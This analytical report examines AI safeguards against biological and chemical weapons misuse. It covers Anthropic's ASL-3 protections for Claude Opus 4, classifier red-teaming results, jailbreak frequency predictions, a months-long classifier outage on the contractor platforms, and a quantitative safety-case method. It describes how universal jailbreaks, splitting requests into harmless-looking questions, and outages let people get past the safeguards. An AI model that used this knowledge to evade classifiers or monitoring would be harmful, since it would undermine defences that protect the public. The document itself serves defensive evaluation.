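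The VCT score is less helpful for deciding what to block. VCT questions resemble the ones that working virologists ask each other, so a classifier that blocked everything similar would block much of their legitimate work. For a developer that wants to block only troubleshooting on the most dangerous pathogens, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is a better guide, because it covers organisms that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Models also raised novices' scores on this test from 10% to 41%.

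### Whether biology can stand in for chemistry

Neither of the February studies included chemical weapons tasks, but developers often use biological results to set safeguards for both domains. OpenAI, for instance, treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for it.

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an article in a newsletter about open-source intelligence, argues that this practice hides chemical risk. Chemical weapons differ from biological ones in their starting materials, their supply chains and the traces they leave, so a model's chemical abilities could grow without triggering a warning designed for biology. The article adds that existing chemical benchmarks test only whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses dangerous chemistry, not whether it could help an analyst spot a weapons programme in public records. It presents a March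 2026 report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, as official recognition of the problem. But the commentary the article cites for its central criticism dates from November 2025, before that report, so the argument is best read as the article's own.

The obstacles also differ. Unlike a pathogen, a chemical can't multiply after release, so its harm depends on how much an attacker makes and spreads. Large-scale production and dispersal therefore matter more in chemistry. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the cult could have killed hundreds if it had spread the agent as it first planned. A test on failed virology experiments wouldn't show whether a model could have helped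 with dispersal.

The case for using biology evaluations as a proxy for chemistry is that the skills overlap. Planning an experiment, interpreting a measurement and working out why a procedure failed are much the same in both fields, and toxins belong to both. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together across domains, as METR notes, so a model that is excellent at biology is unlikely to be very weak at chemistry. Since the worst biological attack would probably be far deadlier than the worst chemical one, a threshold set for biology may well trigger safeguards against chemical misuse early enough.

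Under this view, a developer can use one threshold for chemistry and biology and switch on safeguards for both at once. If the critics are right, chemistry needs its own threshold, tests of planning and scaling up production, and a classifier trained on chemical requests. It would also need cooperation with chemical suppliers, because DNA screening does not stop anyone from buying precursors. Some blocks might be looser because the maximum harm is lower.

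A model's biology score is a more convincing proxy for its chemical ability when developers are deciding whether to turn safeguards on than when they are deciding what those safeguards should block. The proxy is least reliable when the score is low. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data, the biology score may fall while chemical ability stays the same, and the low score would then give false reassurance about chemistry.

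### Sceptical and precautionary readings

Sceptics about AI-enabled biological weapons think the Active Site result shows that an attacker needs much more than information. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker must get many physical steps right in sequence. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing them all is below 1%, and help with a few steps would barely change this.

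The arithmetic is right, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If a model raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 8%, a tenfold increase. The overall effect depends on whether models help a lot with one or two steps or a little with nearly all of them. Active Site's intermediate results hint at the second pattern, at least in the laboratory. They don't cover obtaining materials, setting up premises or releasing anything. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Steph Guerra, stresses that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process.

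Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, raises a different objection in Hindustan Times, that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. The February studies support this. Novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely confident of an answer at the computer. But the objection gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, because novices then have fewer errors to catch.

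An attack requires motive as well as skill. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so many people have relevant skills and no wish to use them for harm. Transformer contrasts this with the worry of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will give those skills to people who do want to cause harm. Both points can be true. If attacks are rare because few people have both the motive and the skill, making expertise easier to get is dangerous even though most experts are harmless.

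The precautionary argument is mainly about timing. RAND warns that some safeguards take years to build and test, so waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a period without adequate protection. In its post, METR makes the same point about classifiers, which probably took teams of engineers months to develop. METR adds that early use gives developers time to reduce false positives before the safeguard becomes essential.

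The evidence from 2026 favours adding classifiers and monitoring to models now, provided that they are narrow and the developer can loosen them later. Uplift on computer-based tasks is large, the laboratory result is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect, and the errors that held novices back in 2025 are disappearing. The evidence gives little support for blocking whole areas of biology, since no public trial has shown that a novice with a model can do the laboratory work reliably. Classifiers and monitoring will sometimes block honest scientists, which people who favour precaution accept. Sceptics would instead keep restrictions on models light and focus on screening DNA orders and controlling materials.

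Developers could also decide in advance how they would respond to the next trial. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% succeeded without them. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. When the same forecasters learned the real result, their median estimate had fallen only from 0.3% to 0.2%. A developer that thinks a gap of 20 percentage points would call for stricter safeguards could commit to that threshold now. It could also commit to the trial size and the upper limit on uplift that would justify relaxing its safeguards.

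## Claude Opus 4 and safeguards adopted before the danger was confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse than any of its earlier models had, although its tests had not established whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision. A companion document, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), argues that the safeguards were sufficient and predicts how often they would fail.

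### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, pairs capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent misuse and theft of the weights. A model requires ASL-3 if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares that help with what the same people could have done using the tools of 2023.

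According to Anthropic's announcement, the policy requires the higher level for a model that reaches a threshold or that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it. On that wording, uncertainty alone made ASL-3 compulsory. Anthropic nevertheless described the step as a precaution that its policy allowed, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it was still unclear whether they were necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it expected to learn from their faults.

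Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model is safely below a threshold, and rule-in tests, where a high score shows that it has crossed one. It relied mainly on rule-out tests for Opus 4 and the less capable Sonnet 4.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning an attack | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
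| First long virology task | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had an unprotected Opus 4 and 42% for those with Sonnet 4.

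Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out danger. This was sensible because the groups were so small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If the true averages lay at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial also could not have shown that a model had crossed the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only four times as high.

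The same uncertainty applies to Sonnet 4. By this reasoning, its ratio could have been as high as 4.4. Both of its virology scores also fell between the two thresholds, where scores call for more evaluation under Anthropic's method. The case for treating Sonnet 4 differently from Opus 4 came from comparisons with other models. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released under ASL-2, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the weapons process, and some other outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These comparisons justify more concern about Opus 4, but they are weaker evidence that Sonnet 4 was safely below the threshold.

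Some results were reassuring for both models. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical error, and Deloitte's specialists found mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic was confident that neither model reached the next threshold, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes.

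Soon after the release, Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from these tests. But when the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July, Anthropic was the only one that had reported a human uplift trial.

### Safeguards for an attacker who needs months of help

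In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan described the risk as a novice terrorist getting help to make a far more destructive weapon. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because the work takes a lot of skill and often fails.

Because of this assumption, Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, above all "highly effective" ones, which leave the quality of the model's answers largely intact. It did not aim to block single facts or jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, since one fact that anyone can look up would not help a novice much.

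*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research behind Anthropic's main safeguard, explains why it matters whether a jailbreak is universal. Novices cannot check the advice they get, so they need a source that is reliable, specific and able to help with nearly every problem. In the paper's simple model of a long project, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting every answer in detail is only 0.6%. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next.

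Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might instead get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without further help. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would benefit much more from ongoing advice. That is probably true, but a short session could still be dangerous.

Classifiers are the main barrier. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained language models to tell the three kinds apart. These classifiers can stop an answer partway through. They are well suited to stopping an attacker who needs many answers, since each exchange is another chance to block something important. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers all four CBRN categories.

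Offline monitoring uses more powerful classifiers that are too slow to run during a conversation, so they can find a jailbreak only after the user has received an answer. Late detection is much more useful if the attacker will need help again, so the value of offline monitoring depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker's project is long.

The bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculated that the top reward comes to $520 an hour for a skilled red-teamer who needs 50 hours. The programme is based on the assumption that people who discover jailbreaks would usually rather report them than sell or publish them, and that at least one of these people will find a jailbreak before an attacker does. Outside firms also search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

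Rapid response depends on Anthropic fixing a jailbreak before an attacker has finished using it. The company expected that adjusting its classifiers would often take one to ten days, but that fixing a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

Vetted exemptions are Anthropic's form of trusted access. Anthropic's staff check an organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules, then continue to monitor its use. The arrangement depends on staff being able to tell an honest laboratory from a front for an attacker. Exemptions also support the other safeguards, because a scientist who can apply for access has less reason to look for a jailbreak.

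An attacker with a private copy of the model could bypass all of these safeguards, so Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, designed mainly to stop sophisticated non-state groups. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the model's weights are so large, copying them under this limit would be slow enough to give staff time to notice.

### The red-teaming evidence

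The largest tests of the classifiers took place before Anthropic built the version it deployed. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten CBRN questions from a model guarded by a prototype, and estimated that 183 took an active part. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was too strict for public use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later version, trained on chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without classifiers.

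In a separate public challenge, red-teamers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average.

The 50-hour figure could overstate or understate the difficulty for a real attacker. The red-teamers got feedback from an automated grader, which a novice would not have, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. But a novice who copies a published jailbreak may need none of that effort. The result is therefore better evidence of how often new jailbreaks will appear than of how hard they are to use.

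Successful jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers worse. Based on the sum of Anthropic's average scores for the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained about 69% of the key details in an unprotected model's answers. The company acknowledged that this probably overstates the drop in quality, because red-teamers moved to the next question as soon as they had passed one. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

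This evidence concerns Anthropic's method more than the product it released. The challenge tested earlier classifiers on chemical questions. The deployed classifiers were smaller, were designed to produce fewer false positives, and at first covered only biology. Anthropic accepted that the deployed system might be less robust.

Anthropic ran automated tests on the release candidate. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, and 100% of the material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack. A question counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer. Anthropic did not expect to reach 100% on the two benchmarks, because their creators had left out the most dangerous material. The 72.3% result suggests that the classifiers would block some ordinary virology.

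Anthropic also tested whether it could repair the classifiers quickly. It split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming by date, generated variations on the older attacks, retrained a classifier on them and tested it on the newer attacks. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could take days.

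The repair raised the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test was easier than real life, because the newer attacks came from the same red-teaming programme and nobody had designed them to beat the retrained classifier.

The most informative experiment, also one of the smallest, resembles the design that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had proposed to NIST. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, one had an unprotected model, and one had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Participants each spent up to 16 hours writing a plan to acquire an infectious virus.

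People with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups, while those with the jailbreak did no better than those with internet search. This supports the idea that an attacker can get past the classifiers and still get poor advice. But with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also interrupted the jailbreak group, which got an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would worsen a model's answers as much.

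### The one-day-in-five prediction

From this evidence, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". Outsiders could in principle check this prediction. The protection this offers against an attacker who needs, say, 60 days of help depends on how the attacker uses the available days.

| | One day in ten | One day in five |
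|---|---|---|
| Usable days during a 60-day project | 6 | 12 |
| Time needed to collect 60 usable days | 600 days | 300 days |
| Usable days in a year | About 37 | 73 |

If the attacker needs a working jailbreak on 60 separate days, the safeguards stretch a two-month project to between ten and twenty months. The attacker then has more time to make a mistake or lose interest, and investigators have more time to find the attacker. But an attacker who can save up questions needs far fewer days. Six usable days are plenty for dozens of questions, as long as the answers don't depend on experiments the attacker has yet to do.

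The spacing of usable days also matters. If a jailbreak works for one day in every ten, an attacker who gets stuck at a random moment waits about four days on average. If it works for ten days in every hundred, the average wait is about forty days. Long gaps therefore disrupt a project more, but the long openings between them are more useful to an attacker who can prepare questions in advance. At one usable day in five, a single 73-day opening each year would satisfy the prediction and still cover the whole 60-day project.

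Anthropic's plan for fast repairs was meant to prevent such long openings. Its published report does not show how it arrived at its prediction of one day in five to ten, but the figure must depend on how often jailbreaks appear and how long they last. If one new public jailbreak appeared each month and was fixed in three days, a jailbreak would be available one day in ten. If each repair took the full ten days that Anthropic allowed for a rapid response, one would be available one day in three, well above the predicted range.

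Anthropic said that if jailbreaks turned out to be far more common, it would very likely notice and could "consider costly remediations". It promised to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of learning about any change that seriously weakened its argument, and to do a full reassessment at least once a year. These commitments make the prediction more useful, although the company did not say how common jailbreaks would have to be before it had to restrict the model.

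### Seven routes and no numerical target

The prediction covers only one of the seven ways in which Anthropic thought an attacker might get substantial help.

| Route | Main obstacle, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Using a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and the company can notice and fix them quickly |
| Finding a private one | The attacker would have to find it well before bug hunters and other red-teamers |
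| Getting a private one from somebody else | The seller and other buyers would have to keep it secret, and buying it risks detection |
| Exploiting a trusted user's exemption | Anthropic vets these users, monitors them and looks for leaked access keys |
| Stealing the weights | Security controls should stop most attackers |
| Using a stolen copy that somebody else has spread | The thief would have to distribute it before Anthropic could have it shut down |
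| Asking harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to recognise this |

Anthropic considered a public jailbreak the most likely route and called the others unlikely, but gave no probabilities for them. Its argument about harmless-looking questions is the weakest, because it relies on what the classifiers are supposed to do. Later misuse cases show why such questions matter. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) described five cases of potentially dangerous biology between late 2025 and mid-2026, involving working scientists and state-backed groups. According to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, such people rarely ask for a weapon outright but seek specialised help a little at a time. The ASL-3 threat model concentrated on novices, who are easier to recognise because they need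 so much help.

Anthropic also declined to say how low the total risk had to be. It argued that nobody could ground a numerical target in real-world statistics, because the danger of AI-assisted CBRN attacks was still uncertain. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Without a numerical target, the company interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

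This meant that Anthropic had written the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had complied. Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, as requiring protection against unlikely paths or safeguards that never fail. It argued that the policy provides for monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if the defences had to be perfect. The policy also calls for a "proportional" and "iterative" approach, and Anthropic thought a stricter reading would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits.

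The reply is convincing about perfect safeguards, which no developer could achieve, but less convincing about the large gap between perfection and "significant obstacles". Anthropic reasoned that when it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that the standard committed it to changing this. It had clearly succeeded by that measure, but a large improvement can still leave too much risk. The policy also calls for the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was "within the accepted risk range", which is difficult without defining that range. The one-day-in-five prediction comes closest to defining it.

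A company that interprets its own rules can also change them, which gave outsiders another reason to worry. At the time of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic might have abandoned a promise about ASL-4 from the first version of its policy. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, although the page listing the policy's versions did not explicitly highlight it.

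### Jailbreaks and outages after the release

Later red-teaming confirmed that people could find universal jailbreaks, and that better classifiers made this harder. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's older design, which had separate classifiers for requests and answers, with three newer ones. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. By the red-teamers' own estimates, these took an average of 27 hours, compared with 50 hours in the earlier public challenge. The two tests used different questions and estimated time differently, so the drop doesn't prove that the task had become easier, but 50 hours was clearly not a reliable minimum.

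Red-teamers attacked the newest system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, for about 1,700 hours without finding such a jailbreak. The system also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers did find one serious vulnerability, an attack that drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. The apparent improvement is large but rests on small numbers. If the newest system had been no better than the old one, red-teamers would still have had roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding one vulnerability or none.

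People outside the bounty programme had more success against an intermediate version. Cunningham and colleagues reported that experts found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences and built a system that improved weak attacks automatically. Anthropic used their findings to strengthen its safeguards. It had considered it unlikely that an attacker would find a private jailbreak, but these results show that skilled people could. They do not count against a prediction about public jailbreaks, because the testers reported theirs privately.

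Outsiders would struggle to count the days on which a public jailbreak was available, because they would need to know when each one started and stopped working and whether its answers were good enough to help an attacker. In 2026, for example, a researcher publicised an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Only Anthropic could review recent usage, and it said its review had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

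The evidence about outages is much clearer. In a footnote to its prediction, Anthropic had said that an outage of its output classifiers, during which the model answered harmful requests, would be somewhat like a period with a public universal jailbreak, but worse. It expected such outages to be rare.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025, the month Claude Opus 4 was released, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even a relatively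 unsophisticated attacker.

Anthropic later had a model search every message people had sent on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of which came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could be used for both good and harm, but no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

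The outage doesn't disprove the one-day-in-five prediction, which concerned jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search. But an attacker who got one of these jobs could have had 60 days of help without needing a jailbreak. None of Anthropic's seven routes covers this. The closest is the abuse of a trusted user's exemption, but the company had not vetted the contractors as trusted users and was not monitoring them.

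Anthropic also had some warning that software faults could defeat good classifiers. In the first red-teaming programme, one apparent universal jailbreak was actually an error that let text through after a classifier had flagged it, and Sharma and colleagues recommended testing the surrounding systems as well as the classifiers. In the safeguards report, Anthropic promised to check that protection was consistent across its products. These checks either left out the contractor platforms or did not detect that the classifiers there were off.

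Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers on the contractor platforms were still off, and did not count those platforms among the sources of risk. In August, The Next Web reported, the company revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that in the spring of 2026 a few contractors had separately obtained an access key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks without biology classifiers that block misuse. Anthropic said that discovering the longer outage had made it think other, similar problems were more likely to exist.

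## A safety case that turns evasion time into a risk estimate

Anthropic defended its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without stating how much risk was acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes how a developer could make such an argument with numbers. The hypothetical developer measures how long testers need to get past its safeguards, converts that time into an estimate of extra harm per year, and releases the model only if the estimate is below a threshold. The researchers came from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and MATS, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

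### The UK principles

The safety case follows five steps that AISI published in February 2025. The table pairs the advice in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* with what the hypothetical developer does.

| Step | AISI's advice | The hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Say what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what this assumes | Promises to keep expected harm below a numerical threshold |
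| Plan the safeguards | List the measures that block harmful answers, control access, and keep both working over time | Combines refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily repairs |
| Gather evidence | Use red-teaming and other tests, and involve third parties | Measures evasion time and puts it into a risk model |
| Plan regular reassessment | Keep testing as new jailbreaks appear | Red-teams continuously and corrects problems within a month |
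| Decide whether this is enough | Write a justification and let outsiders criticise it | Writes a safety case |

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how strong its safeguards need to be. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post announcing the safety case, argues that developers could make more transparent release decisions if they set thresholds on measured safeguard strength. To set a threshold, they need a way to convert hours of red-teaming into an estimate of harm.

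### Measuring how long evasion takes

The capability evaluation comes first because it determines which argument the developer can use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability safety case, the argument that the model cannot give dangerous help, from a control safety case, the argument that safeguards keep people from getting it. Clymer and colleagues assume that tests have already shown the unprotected model to be dangerous, so the developer can no longer make an inability case.

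In the safety case's threat model, the attacker is a novice acting alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of such an attempt, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The developer keeps this set from the team that builds the safeguards, so the team cannot tune the safeguards to it.

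Red-teamers then try to get the requested information. They may reword a request, split it into parts, or start with the requests that look easiest. A grader scores each result from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's. Each person's safeguard evasion curve plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. For example, a curve that reaches ten requests at 80 hours means that person needed 80 hours of evasion to get ten answers.

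Account bans would disrupt this test, because red-teamers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. So the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot try. If a new account takes 12 hours to obtain and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 36 hours to that person's curve.

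The test also has to adjust the timing of repairs. The developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. A real attacker would have little use for so many answers at once, since most of the work happens away from the computer. During the test, the developer therefore also updates its safeguards after every three successful requests, because experts think a novice could use at most three answers in a day.

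Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the period it tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, which is one reason they want red-teaming to continue after release.

### The uplift model

The uplift model converts evasion time into expected harm by comparing a world with the protected assistant to one with no assistant. Ordinary red-teaming lacks this comparison. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises usually end once harmful text appears, and reports on them rarely include measurements of what the same people could do with conventional tools.

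The model has four equations:

1. U = Rₚₒₛₜ − Rₙₒₙₑ
2. Rₙₒₙₑ = a × D × ∫ pₙₒₙₑ(t) f(t) dt
3. Rₚₒₛₜ = a × D × ∫ pₚₒₛₜ(t) f(t) dt
4. pₚₒₛₜ(r/Q + E(r)) = pₚᵣₑ(r/Q)

Both integrals run over all possible attempt lengths, from zero upwards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| U | Uplift, the extra expected harm per year from the protected assistant | Equation 1 |
| Rₙₒₙₑ, Rₚₒₛₜ | Expected harm per year with no assistant and with the protected one | Equations 2 and 3 |
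| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| t | Time that an attacker invests in an attempt | Variable |
| f(t) | Probability density of t, which describes how common attempts of each length are | Expert estimate |
| pₙₒₙₑ(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert estimate |
| pₚᵣₑ(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected assistant | Expert estimate based on capability evaluations |
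| pₚₒₛₜ(t) | Chance of success after time t with the protected assistant | Equation 4 |
| r | Number of harmful requests answered so far | Variable |
| Q | Requests an attacker completes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant | Expert estimate based on capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers | Safeguard evaluation |

Equations 2 and 3 average the chance of success, which depends on an attempt's length, over all attempts, then multiply it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Equation 4 uses the red-team results, assuming that an attacker with r answers has made the same progress with or without safeguards. Getting that far takes time r/Q without safeguards and r/Q plus the evasion time E(r) with them.

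The published version of equation 2 mistakenly uses pₚᵣₑ, the success curve for the unprotected assistant, where the definitions require pₙₒₙₑ. With the wrong curve, equation 1 would compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one. Since safeguards can only add time, uplift could never be positive, and every model would pass.

The equations also rest on simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", according to Clymer and colleagues. For example, they assume that the same number of people make attempts whether or not the assistant exists, and that each attempt is independent. They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the assistant helps only by saving them time. The fixed number of attempts is the most doubtful assumption, because a model can also affect people's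 motivation to try.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, each lasting 5.1 months on average. Each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and one percentage point with an unprotected assistant. Because the chance grows linearly with time, only the average length of the attempts matters. The example counts successes instead of damage, which is the same as setting D to 1.

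| Situation | Added chance per month | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 10 × 0.2% × 5.1 = 0.102 | None |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 10 × 1% × 5.1 = 0.51 | 0.408 |
| Safeguards that triple the time needed | 0.33% | 0.51 ÷ 3 = 0.17 | 0.068 |

If the permitted uplift is 0.1, the protected assistant passes and the unprotected one fails. (A real limit for mass-casualty weapons would have to be far lower, since 0.1 allows one extra success every ten years.)

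The developer can also run the calculation backwards to find how strong its safeguards must be. The limit allows 0.102 + 0.1 = 0.202 successes a year in total, so safeguards must multiply the time needed by 0.51 ÷ 0.202, or about 2.5. If the next model doubles the added chance to 2% a month, the required multiple doubles to about 5. In this method the capability evaluation determines how strict the safeguards must be, whereas NIST's draft guidance leaves that to each developer's judgement.

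To compare this requirement with an evasion curve, suppose an attacker works 160 hours and makes 30 requests a month. For a multiple of 2.5, evasion must take about 8 hours per answer, and for a multiple of 5, about 22 hours. Evasion time has to rise more steeply than capability because the attacker's ordinary work takes as long as before.

The developer has to calculate the risk for each curve and then average the risks, because averaging the times first can hide a risk above the limit. Suppose half of all attackers find a jailbreak that removes any delay, while safeguards slow the other half twentyfold. The average multiple is 10.5, far above the required 2.5, but the first half alone would produce 0.255 expected successes a year, which exceeds the limit of 0.202.

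The number of attempts matters just as much. If the assistant's availability raised attempts from ten to fifteen a year, safeguards that triple the time would allow 0.255 successes a year, and uplift would rise from 0.068 to 0.153. The model would fail even though nobody had found a new way past its safeguards.

### The one-month correction policy

Safeguards can weaken after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps red-teaming throughout deployment, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. Correction usually means improving the safeguards, but in an extreme case the developer restricts access to the model.

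Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit for a correction arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. Simulated novices begin attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards at once. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and then advance as quickly as they would with the unprotected assistant. The risk rises gradually because attempts that end the next day have had only one day of unrestricted help. In the published run, three months pass before the annual rate of harm exceeds the threshold, so a correction within one month comes in time.

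That margin depends heavily on the inputs. In the invented example, safeguards that triple the time leave the rate at 0.17, close to the limit of 0.202. After a total failure, each month of unrestricted help adds about 0.067, so the rate passes the limit in roughly two weeks. If every attempt lasts 5.1 months, safeguards would have to multiply the time by about 4, instead of 2.5, to keep the rate below the limit for a full month after such a failure. A developer that could make repairs within a week would need to multiply it by only about 2.7, so slower repairs require stronger safeguards from the start.

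The policy leaves some doubt about when the month begins. In the summary of the safety case, the month starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which would allow risk to stay above it for a month. In both versions, the time it takes to notice a jailbreak also reduces the margin.

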